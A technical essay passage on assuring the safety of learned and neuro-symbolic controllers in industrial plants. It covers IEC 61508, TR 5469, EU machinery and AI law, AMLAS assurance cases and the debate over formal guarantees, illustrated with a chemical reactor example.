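Clause 10.2.3 covers supervisors that keep a model's outputs within a safe range, an arrangement also called a safety cage. The report advises making the range as wide as safety permits, because a tight, simple limit can make the learned model merely imitate the limiter. In the reactor, for example, the jacket removes 4 °C per step, so a fixed cap on the feed must be 4 to be safe at 150 °C. Under that cap, a batch that starts at 100 °C can never get warmer, whatever the controller has learned. A cap of 154 − T, where T is the current temperature, permits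 a feed of 9 until the mixture reaches 145 °C and is just as safe if T is accurate.

The report also warns that a limit calculated from the present input is usually unsuitable for a system whose state responds with a delay. It recommends methods such as barrier functions, but describes the resulting invariant sets as conservative and suggests using them to decide when to switch to a conventional controller.

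#### Redundancy and statistics

For designs in which several models vote, TR 5469 recommends varying the development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It describes training models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases, but the experiments with independently written programs cast doubt on whether this works. TR 5469 also proposes using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulation can only rule out the causes that its designers included.

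Statistical testing gives a confidence interval for the error, not a hard upper limit, and it requires test data that resemble operation. The report advises including more of the rare events that would do the most harm. This is sensible, but the raw test failure rate then no longer estimates the failure rate in the plant. Suppose cooling fails in one batch in 1,000 but in half of the tests, and the model fails 2% of the tests with a cooling failure and no others. It fails 1% of all tests, but its expected failure rate in operation is 0.02 × 0.001, or one batch in 50,000.

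#### Applying software methods to networks

An annex explains how far each technique in the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian" is hard to trace to a learned model because engineers would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Some sensor standards avoid this problem by specifying a measurement and its tolerance, whatever technology produces it. For the reactor, the equivalent would be "the estimate shall be within 2 °C of the mixture's true temperature under the following conditions". This wording makes grounding a testable requirement, though engineers still need to list the right conditions.

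Code coverage is much less informative for a network than for ordinary software. A test suite achieves full coverage when it has run every line of code. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test may run every line while leaving almost the whole input space untested. According to the annex, coverage is an acceptable measure for the supporting code, but the inputs are difficult to cover. The annex also describes some level of formal proof as possible, but a proof of a whole AI application as hardly possible. The verified networks in the competition results were mostly single components, so they do not contradict this.

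### What IEC 61508 said about AI in 2010

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as one row in a table of software architecture techniques. The entry concerns AI used to correct faults in a safety system. It is the basis for a broader claim that engineers often repeat, that the standard advises against AI above SIL 1. Analog Devices' company blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard this way and adds that it is neutral at SIL 1. The entry does not assess a learned temperature estimator, and it is even less relevant to a learned feed controller protected by a conventional shutdown.

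In the tables of IEC 61508, "not recommended" marks a technique as strongly discouraged but not banned. A firm that uses the technique anyway should justify its choice, and an assessor would probably demand a good deal of evidence.

The neighbouring row on "dynamic reconfiguration" may matter more for models that keep learning. TR 5469 treats a robot's own continual learning as a possible case of this, because the software changes its weights while in use. Updates that engineers release through a managed process are a different case. TR 5469 also says that both rows were under review for the next edition.

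AI was not banned outright, but firms had little guidance on using it. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written while TR 5469 was still in preparation, said that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* remains the one to use. The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but catalogue data for that edition (2026) still listed Part 1, the general requirements, as in development after that date.

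The new edition brings the technology classes from TR 5469 into the standard. IEC (2025) added definitions of these classes to the draft of Part 4, and the change list for the final text of Part 1 includes a clarification of scope on AI. But the 2025 drafts were inconsistent about which classes the standard covers. The draft of Part 1 on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers class I, and class II only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of Part 3, on software, lists classes I, II and III together as technologies it applies to.

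The difference matters to a firm with a class III network. The network would have no route to a SIL claim under Part 1's wording, whereas under Part 3's the standard would apply to it, although neither the standard nor TR 5469 provides a sufficient method for assuring it. Part 3's wording may be a drafting slip, since the same draft covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. The change list for the final text of Part 3, in IEC (2026), does not mention AI. Until the final text appears, a cautious firm should plan for the narrower scope in Part 1.

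The scope matters because software achieves a SIL by meeting the standard's requirements. Although engineers generally cannot quantify systematic failures, the draft allows a firm to treat the target failure rate as achieved if it has met all of those requirements. For ordinary software, they are based on decades of experience with particular kinds of mistakes. The same claim about a learned model would be meaningless without equally well-founded requirements, which TS 22440 is meant to supply for class II.

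A note in the draft of Part 1 allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could exploit this note by advertising a "SIL 3 computer" that runs a neural network. That description can be accurate even if nobody knows how often the network is wrong. The buyer should ask which safety function has a SIL 3 claim and whether that claim includes the network.

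The new edition also makes changes that affect neuro-symbolic projects without mentioning them. It sets more detailed requirements for competence and for the independence of those who check safety work, and it adds an annex on offline support tools, the programs engineers use to develop and check software. Both a program that verifies networks and a language model that writes shutdown code would count as such tools. Under the 2025 draft, users should classify each tool by how they use it and collect evidence suited to that class, which may include the tool's history of use. Collecting such evidence could be hard for new verifiers, given the faulty results in the 2026 competition.

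Judging by the headings in the draft, the annex on "data driven systems" appears to cover systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, such as a general shutdown program with a table of trip temperatures. It does not appear to be about machine learning, despite the term.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 1 covers the same three situations as TR 5469 and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. Firms are to use it together with their sector's functional safety standard, so it cannot replace IEC 61511 in a chemical plant.

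Part 3 of TS 22440 will contain examples of application. Voting and comment on its committee draft, an early stage, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. If that edition keeps the wording of its draft Part 1, firms will need TS 22440 to use the standard for class II technology. If TS 22440 has not been published by then, firms could find that the standard covers their model but be unable to find out what it requires of them.

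Even when TS 22440 is complete, it will be a specification, not a full standard. Assessors will have little experience with it, and two of them could disagree about whether the same network belongs in class II.

### Process and machinery standards

Plant operators seldom apply IEC 61508 directly. Slides from an International Society of Automation event associate it with product development (ISA, 2024). Process plants use IEC 61511, and machinery builders use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849. The current edition of IEC 61511-1 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026).

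IEC 61511 requires a plan that names every safety activity and the person responsible for it. It also requires independent reviews, called functional safety assessments, before start-up and at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. Operators must record failures and use them to update the calculated reliability of each safety function. If a function performs worse than its SIL requires, they must improve it.

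This cycle suits valves and probes, which change slowly, but a firm that retrained a learned estimator every month would produce 60 versions between two assessments five years apart. TR 5469 therefore advises engineers to plan for such changes, with a written protocol for changing the model and defined actions for each kind of trigger. For the reactor, the protocol might require engineers to repeat the calibration tests after replacing a sensor, and an independent reviewer to check each new version before it supplies estimates to the rule checker.

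Operating experience can count as evidence, but even hardware needs a great deal of it. IEC 61508 can allow less redundant equipment if a manufacturer has extensive field data. The certification company Exida suggests at least 30 million operating hours across ten or more applications. Four years at the Yokkaichi column come to about 35,000 hours at a single site, less than 1/800 of that figure. A software upgrade can also invalidate earlier data.

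Edition 2.2 of IEC 62061, issued in March (IEC, 2026), covers safety-related control systems for machinery, such as one that stops a robot when somebody opens a gate. It includes requirements on the independence of software verification and validation. These would apply to a hand-written rule that limits a learned robot controller if the builder relies on the rule for safety.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as robots and presses. It also covers the reactor's stirrer, but the vessel falls mainly under the law on pressure equipment.

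Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must involve an independent conformity assessment body before selling a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers of many other machines may assess conformity themselves. The requirement for outside assessment also covers machinery with such a system built in, but only that system is assessed. In both cases, the requirement applies only if the learned system performs a safety function. It does not apply to a learned controller that only improves a robot's speed while a conventional system protects the people nearby.

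The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly fits the term. A network that engineers train once and then freeze is harder to classify, because its behaviour evolved during training but no longer changes. Manufacturers of frozen networks should settle the question with an assessment body early, since the answer determines whether they can certify the product themselves.

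Under the Regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, a requirement that resembles a hard constraint. A shield that blocks every command to leave a permitted zone could help show compliance, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the machine can determine its position and stop before the edge of the zone. The Regulation also requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and that the machine records data on safety-related decisions.

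The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI across the economy. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product needs third-party assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes machinery among those products. A separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not ordinary chemical reactors. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

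The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until the supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Manufacturers therefore need to check the latest consolidated version of the Act rather than rely on the 2024 dates. They also need to check how that version divides duties on machinery between the Act and the Machinery Regulation.

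### Guidance from security agencies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, from power stations to production lines. The guidance is not law, but its readers include operators of critical infrastructure, whose regulators may well consult it.

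The agencies advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

This advice concerns decisions during operation. A language model that proposes a rule for an engineer to check has a different role and would fall under one of TR 5469's development levels. This distinction stops mattering if nobody checks the rule properly, because a misunderstanding like the one about signal X22 in the gripper task would then pass from the model into the machine, even though the model never runs there.

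The advice would also apply to a neuro-symbolic design in which a language model interprets the situation and a logic program chooses the action, because the model's interpretation can determine which action the program chooses. For example, if the model reads an operator's note, "cooling back to normal after valve work", and sets the symbol "cooling available" to true, the logic program then permits the feed.

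### Credit for neuro-symbolic designs

None of these texts sets a lower requirement for a system because it combines a neural network with rules, and the rules do not take the system outside the AI Act. A recital to the Act lists logic-based systems that infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representations among its examples of AI, so a reasoning engine that draws its own conclusions from a knowledge base may be covered. The recital excludes simple systems that automatically carry out rules written entirely by people, so a conventional interlock falls outside the definition.

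IEC 61508 recognises formal methods but gives them no special status. One table in the 2010 edition, on avoiding mistakes in hardware design, lists them as "recommended" from SIL 2 upwards and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. Designers must choose at least one measure from a group that also includes checklists, simulation and inspections, so a firm can meet this requirement without using formal methods.

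BSI's newer *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), the British edition of IEC TS 61508-3-2, is dedicated to mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. This technical specification, which the third edition of IEC 61508-3 refers to, is a natural basis for a proof that the reactor's rule checker never permits a feed above its calculated cap. The proof would count towards assurance of the checker, because the checker is software with a written specification, but not of the estimator that supplies the temperature.

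Where a rule sits in the system therefore affects what a firm can claim for it. A penalty in the training loss is part of developing the network, which still needs its own evidence. A proof about an output layer supports the specific claim that outputs stay within a limit. An independent shutdown can carry a SIL under existing standards. If two suppliers rely on the same shutdown for all the required risk reduction, and only one adds an elaborate logic layer to its network, that supplier's reactor gets no higher SIL than the other's.

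## Building the assurance case

A firm may have a proof about its shield, test results for its temperature estimator and failure records for its valves, and still be unable to say whether the vessel is safe. Each piece of evidence supports a different claim. An assurance case is the written argument that shows how these claims together support the conclusion that the vessel is safe. It is called a safety case if it concerns only safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) stress in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that such a case applies only to a given use in a given environment, so a case for one reactor doesn't automatically cover the same controller on another.

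### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the probe never reads more than 2 °C too low". Evidence is whatever supports it, such as a calibration record. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim, and why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Engineers often diagram these in Goal Structuring Notation, which links a top claim to the evidence through smaller claims.

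A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false or its support inadequate. For example, the calibration record may belong to a different probe. It may be for the right probe but come from a well-stirred water bath, which is weak evidence about a probe beside the vessel's cold wall. Or somebody may find a batch in which the probe read 4 °C too low. Engineers answer a defeater with more evidence, change the design so that it no longer matters, or record it as a remaining doubt. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* wrote templates for recording defeaters and held two workshops on them with outside experts.

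### AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is the best-known method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages. The right-hand column applies them to the reactor's temperature estimator and does not come from AMLAS.

| Stage | What engineers have to establish | For the temperature estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the rest of the system needs from the component | Its errors must not delay a shutdown |
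| 2. Requirements | The same need in measurable terms | At most 2 °C too low, for every product and cooling rate |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Batches with reliable reference temperatures, including cooling failures |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training suit the requirements | A log of the models tried and their test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on new inputs | Tests on batches the developers have never seen, or a proof |
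| 6. Deployment | It still does so inside the real system | Trials with the plant's own sensors and computer |

Engineers often have to go back a stage. If the estimator fails its verification tests at low coolant flow, for example, they may need more data or a different requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces.

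AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the component's safety requirements are already right, and it leaves the proof of that to the case for the whole system. It also leaves its users to show that the test equipment represents the real system well enough, that any formal model used in a proof represents the network, and that the proof's assumptions about the surroundings are true. Showing the last two is the hard part of most guarantees for neuro-symbolic systems, so a firm can follow AMLAS closely and still have most of that work to do.

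The method is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, and the reactor's feed controller may not learn that way. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. There, stages 3 and 4 overlap because the reward that engineers choose for training affects which situations the controller explores, and so which data it learns from.

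### A driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train whose learned system has to detect obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe it in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They wanted a different starting point from AMLAS because the SMIRK case had produced a huge argument for a very restricted system, and it was still unclear whether the argument was complete.

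The project started from a list of 22 known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each one, the team worked out what it would mean for the train, set a checkable requirement, and chose how to produce the evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates these steps on one component, which marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Many requirements need a numerical threshold, and experts often have to choose it by judgement because nobody can calculate how a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

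The team found suitable methods for most of the list. It could not show that it had dealt with four of the weaknesses:

- differences between synthetic training images and real ones
- unreliable performance in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model's outputs, which the project did not address
- gradual changes in the input data during operation, for which methods exist but the project had not applied them

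At least three of these concern inputs that the training data represent badly, and a serious accident may well begin with such an input. The team also left out "concept drift", a change in what the inputs mean, because people on the track will not look different within a train's lifetime. Engineers working on a reactor would have to include it, because the same coolant readings can come to indicate a hotter mixture as deposits build up in the cooling jacket.

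Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge a further defeater of the argument. Dealing with every weakness on the list makes the train safe only if the list is complete, and they do not claim that it is.

DIN's *safe train* reports that the project developed its train system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* adds that the TÜVs, German inspection companies, prepared a conceptual assessment. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a separate project that has since run a real train without a driver during preparation for service and parking. This run shows that the technology can work, but it does not resolve the four open weaknesses.

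### The reactor with a separate shutdown

Suppose the top claim in the reactor's assurance case is that the mixture exceeds 150 °C no more than once in 10 million hours, however badly the learned feed controller behaves. At 135 °C, a conventional shutdown system with its own temperature probe closes the feed valve and turns the cooling to full. The case needs five main claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater that remains |
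|---|---|---|
| The shutdown rules cover every way the mixture can overheat | Hazard study, laboratory measurements of the reaction's heat | A cause nobody thought of, such as a contaminated raw material |
| After the shutdown starts, the mixture warms by at most 13 °C | Heat balance for the worst possible feed, timed tests of the valve | Deposits in the jacket weaken the cooling |
| The probe reads at most 2 °C too low | Calibration, comparison with probes elsewhere in the vessel | A hot spot away from every probe |
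| The shutdown works when needed, at SIL 3 | Failure records for the parts, regular tests, review of the logic | Staff leave an override switched on |
| The feed controller cannot interfere with the shutdown | Wiring drawings, separate power supply, inspection | A later modification connects the two |

None of these claims requires the feed controller's outputs to be correct, so the firm can replace the controller with a better or worse one without changing the argument.

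The claim about the last 13 °C needs particular care because the controller could make it false without interfering with the shutdown. The figure includes only 10 °C for unreacted feed, but far more feed could build up if the controller adds it quickly while the mixture is too cold to react. Engineers can prevent this with conventional parts, using a narrow opening in the pipe to limit the flow and a second trip to close the valve whenever the mixture is too cold or the stirrer stops. Without these protections, the assurance case would depend on the learned controller.

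### The reactor with a learned shutdown signal

If the firm replaces the probe with the learned temperature estimate as the input to the shutdown, the rule, the valve and the trip temperature stay the same. Only the claim about the probe changes, to "the estimate is at most 2 °C too low", but supporting that claim now takes a larger argument than the rest of the case.

| Claim about the estimator | Evidence | Defeater that remains |
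|---|---|---|
| Its input signals are enough to determine the temperature | Heat-transfer analysis, batches with extra probes | Deposits change the relation between signals and temperature |
| Its data cover the conditions in which a shutdown is needed | Batches with cooling failures and stopped stirrers | The hottest data come from a small vessel or a simulator |
| Its dangerous errors are rare enough | Batches that the developers have never seen | Far too few hours of data |
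| A monitor catches inputs it cannot handle | Tests with artificial faults | The monitor misses some, especially if it shares a sensor with the estimator |
| Its errors do not coincide with overfeeding | Different sensors and data for the feed controller | Both use the same estimate |
| It answers in time | Timing measurements on the plant's computer | A delay longer than any measured |

A probe also needs evidence, but it is much easier to get. The probe's reading follows from well-understood physics, engineers can calibrate it in an afternoon, and failure records exist for thousands of similar probes. No comparable records exist for a network trained for one vessel. With failure-free operation as the only evidence, it would take about 3,400 years to show with 95% confidence that the estimator makes a dangerous error less than once in 10 million hours. Testing it only in emergencies would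 be faster, but each test would have to bring a vessel close to its limit.

The shared estimate may weaken the case even more. Suppose the estimator starts to read far too low once in 100,000 hours, and each time the feed controller responds by overfeeding the vessel. With a separate shutdown that fails on one demand in 1,000, this sequence overheats the mixture once in 100 million hours. If the shutdown uses the same estimate, the error that causes the overfeeding also prevents the shutdown. The mixture then overheats once in 100,000 hours, even though the rule is just as correct as it was with the separate shutdown.

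The firm might still have good reason to want the estimate, because it could detect a hot spot that a single probe would miss, which is one of the defeaters in the conventional case. A better design closes the valve when either the probe or the estimate reaches 135 °C. If the estimate is too high, the plant loses some production. If it is too low, the probe still works and the original case still holds, provided that the estimator cannot block the probe's signal. More generally, Hawkins and colleagues argue that a backup without machine learning can reduce what engineers have to prove about the learned component.

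### Joining the parts with contracts

Engineers can connect claims about separate components through assume–guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies what a component needs from its surroundings (its assumption) and what it delivers if that need is met (its guarantee). If the first component's guarantee implies the second's assumption, the two together deliver the second's guarantee whenever the first's assumption holds.

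| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and flow sensors | Calibration within the last six months | Readings within 1% |
| Temperature estimator | Readings within 1%, and a product and cooling conditions covered by its tests | An estimate within 2 °C |
| Shield | An estimate within 2 °C, and a mixture at or below 150 °C now | A feed command that keeps the mixture at or below 150 °C at the next step |
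| Feed valve | Compressed air at normal pressure | No more feed than commanded |

Writing the contracts down exposes gaps. The sensors guarantee the 1%, but no component guarantees that today's product was among those tested. Somebody has to check this before each batch, or a monitor has to during operation. The shield's guarantee about temperature also depends on the valve and on the model of the plant.

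The table's reasoning is also circular if the test conditions stop at 150 °C. The estimator is accurate only while the mixture is below 150 °C, and the shield keeps it there only while the estimator is accurate. Both could fail together, with a mixture at 155 °C and an estimate of 130 °C. The circularity is harmless if engineers argue one time step at a time. The batch starts cold, so the first estimate is accurate. The shield therefore keeps the next temperature within the limit, which makes the next estimate accurate, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. But this argument holds only if every estimate is accurate. After one large error, the mixture may be too hot for the estimator's guarantee to apply, and the contracts don't guarantee that it will return below 150 °C. A shutdown with its own probe does not have this problem.

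Two components can also interpret the same number differently. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a contract specify a value's units, the time to which it applies and its uncertainty. Suppose the estimate is within 2 °C of the temperature one minute ago, and the mixture is warming by 3 °C a minute. The shield then receives a value that can be 5 °C too low, even though the estimator meets its contract.

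### Combining a proof with a test result

The shield's proof guarantees that the mixture stays at or below 150 °C only if the plant model is right and every estimate is within 2 °C of the true value. Tests might show, with 95% confidence, that all estimates are this accurate in at least 99.9% of batches like those tested. If the plant model is right, the proof and the tests together show, with the same confidence, that the mixture stays at or below 150 °C in at least 99.9% of such batches.

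The proof, though certain, does not raise the 99.9%. Averaging the two results and calling the system 99.95% safe would be meaningless, and proving the same theorem again with a second program would not help either. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn against merging proofs, statistics and field records into one confidence score. A single score would hide which assumption the conclusion depends on, and operators need to know that when something changes.

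If an assurance case relies on three statistical claims, each with 95% confidence, engineers can be only 85% confident that all three are true unless they know more about how the claims are related.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives a much lower combined figure, but it requires the failures to be independent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n². *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) relies on this independence between the channels of an obstacle detector for freight trains.

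Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car could look for a pedestrian in several consecutive images and accept the majority result. If each result is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. As with TaxiNet, though, errors can persist from one image to the next, which could remove most of the gain.

### When something changes

An assurance case describes the plant as it was when engineers wrote it. The table shows which parts of the reactor's case they would have to reopen after some common changes.

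| Change | Shutdown with its own probe | Shutdown with the learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm retrains the feed controller | Nothing, if the case already allows for the worst possible feed | Whether the estimator's tests still cover the way the plant runs |
| It retrains the estimator | Nothing | Every claim about the estimator |
| It replaces a pressure sensor | Nothing | The estimator's accuracy and the monitor's alarm limits |
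| It changes the trip temperature | The heat balance and the logic | The same, plus the estimator's accuracy near the new temperature |
| Deposits build up in the jacket | The heat balance | The same, plus the estimator's accuracy |
| It makes a new product | Nearly everything | Nearly everything, plus new data and training |

Contracts can limit how much engineers have to verify again after a component changes. Zheng and colleagues argue that if the new version demonstrably meets the same contract, engineers need not verify the whole system again. If the contract itself changes, they have to check every component that relied on it. For a learned component, though, showing that the new version meets the old contract can take as much evidence as the first version did.

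*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes a largely automated process of training, testing and assessment for repeated updates to the driverless train's software. Zeller and Schnitzer report that many of the tests can run and record their results without human help. Reviews and some decisions about whether a result is good enough still require people.

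One risk of automation is that an unacceptable version may pass by luck. If a firm tests 20 unacceptable versions of an estimator, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to keep the verification data away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those examples. A firm that updates often will also need fresh verification data from time to time, because developers learn a little about the old set from each pass or fail.

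### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much of a safety case formal proof can support. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. They mainly address AI far more powerful than a feed controller, but a shield with a proof and a plant model has the same structure.

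They argue mainly that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Conditions also change after testing. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, then become less safe because other drivers have grown used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

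Zheng and colleagues make a more modest proposal, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, for machines that use large general-purpose AI models. Engineers put contracts and checks around the models, use tests to find failures and set alarm limits, and keep a verified controller ready to take over. They do not try to verify the models themselves. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be formally correct even when the world model it relies on is wrong.

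Sceptics consider this gap decisive. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, not physical objects. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer engineers to work directly on the threats that concern them.

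Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. The hot-water tank's shield used such a model, which gave only ranges for inflow and outflow. She adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they differ. In her view, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this approach at least makes them explicit.

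Monitoring is useful even when a guarantee is real, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. Hatfield-Dodds therefore went too far in replying that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. If deposits weaken the reactor's cooling below the level assumed for the shield, the proof no longer applies, and a monitor might detect the change in time. But the assurance case then also depends on how often the monitor misses such changes. One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI conceded that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for one layer of protection among several.

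Another advocate, Steve Omohundro, argued in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules. Another participant objected that these models work only for particular applications, and that engineers rely heavily on measurements and generous margins to cover what they cannot model. The allowances built into the reactor's trip temperature are such margins. Their accuracy depends on calibrations and heat measurements, but engineers can repeat those measurements.

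The two sides disagree less about industrial plants than about AI in general. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grid control, but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use such closed fields to show that guarantees are feasible, then use the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are necessary. That complaint applies less to a reactor, where the heat of reaction can be measured and few actions are possible. His objection about the world model still applies fully to the learned estimator, because no law of physics limits how large a network's error can be.

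AI can now write many proofs quickly, but this does not make it any quicker to find out whether their assumptions are true. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a design for a factory robot that tightens screws. Software checks the robot's plan against rules, including one that the screw's thread must match the hole and one that limits the torque to 0.6 newton-metres. A vision model identifies the screw's thread size with 70% confidence. In the paper's example, the firm later lowers the torque limit to 0.55 after repeated damage to threads. Every plan made under the old limit could have passed its check, because the software could not detect that 0.6 was too high.
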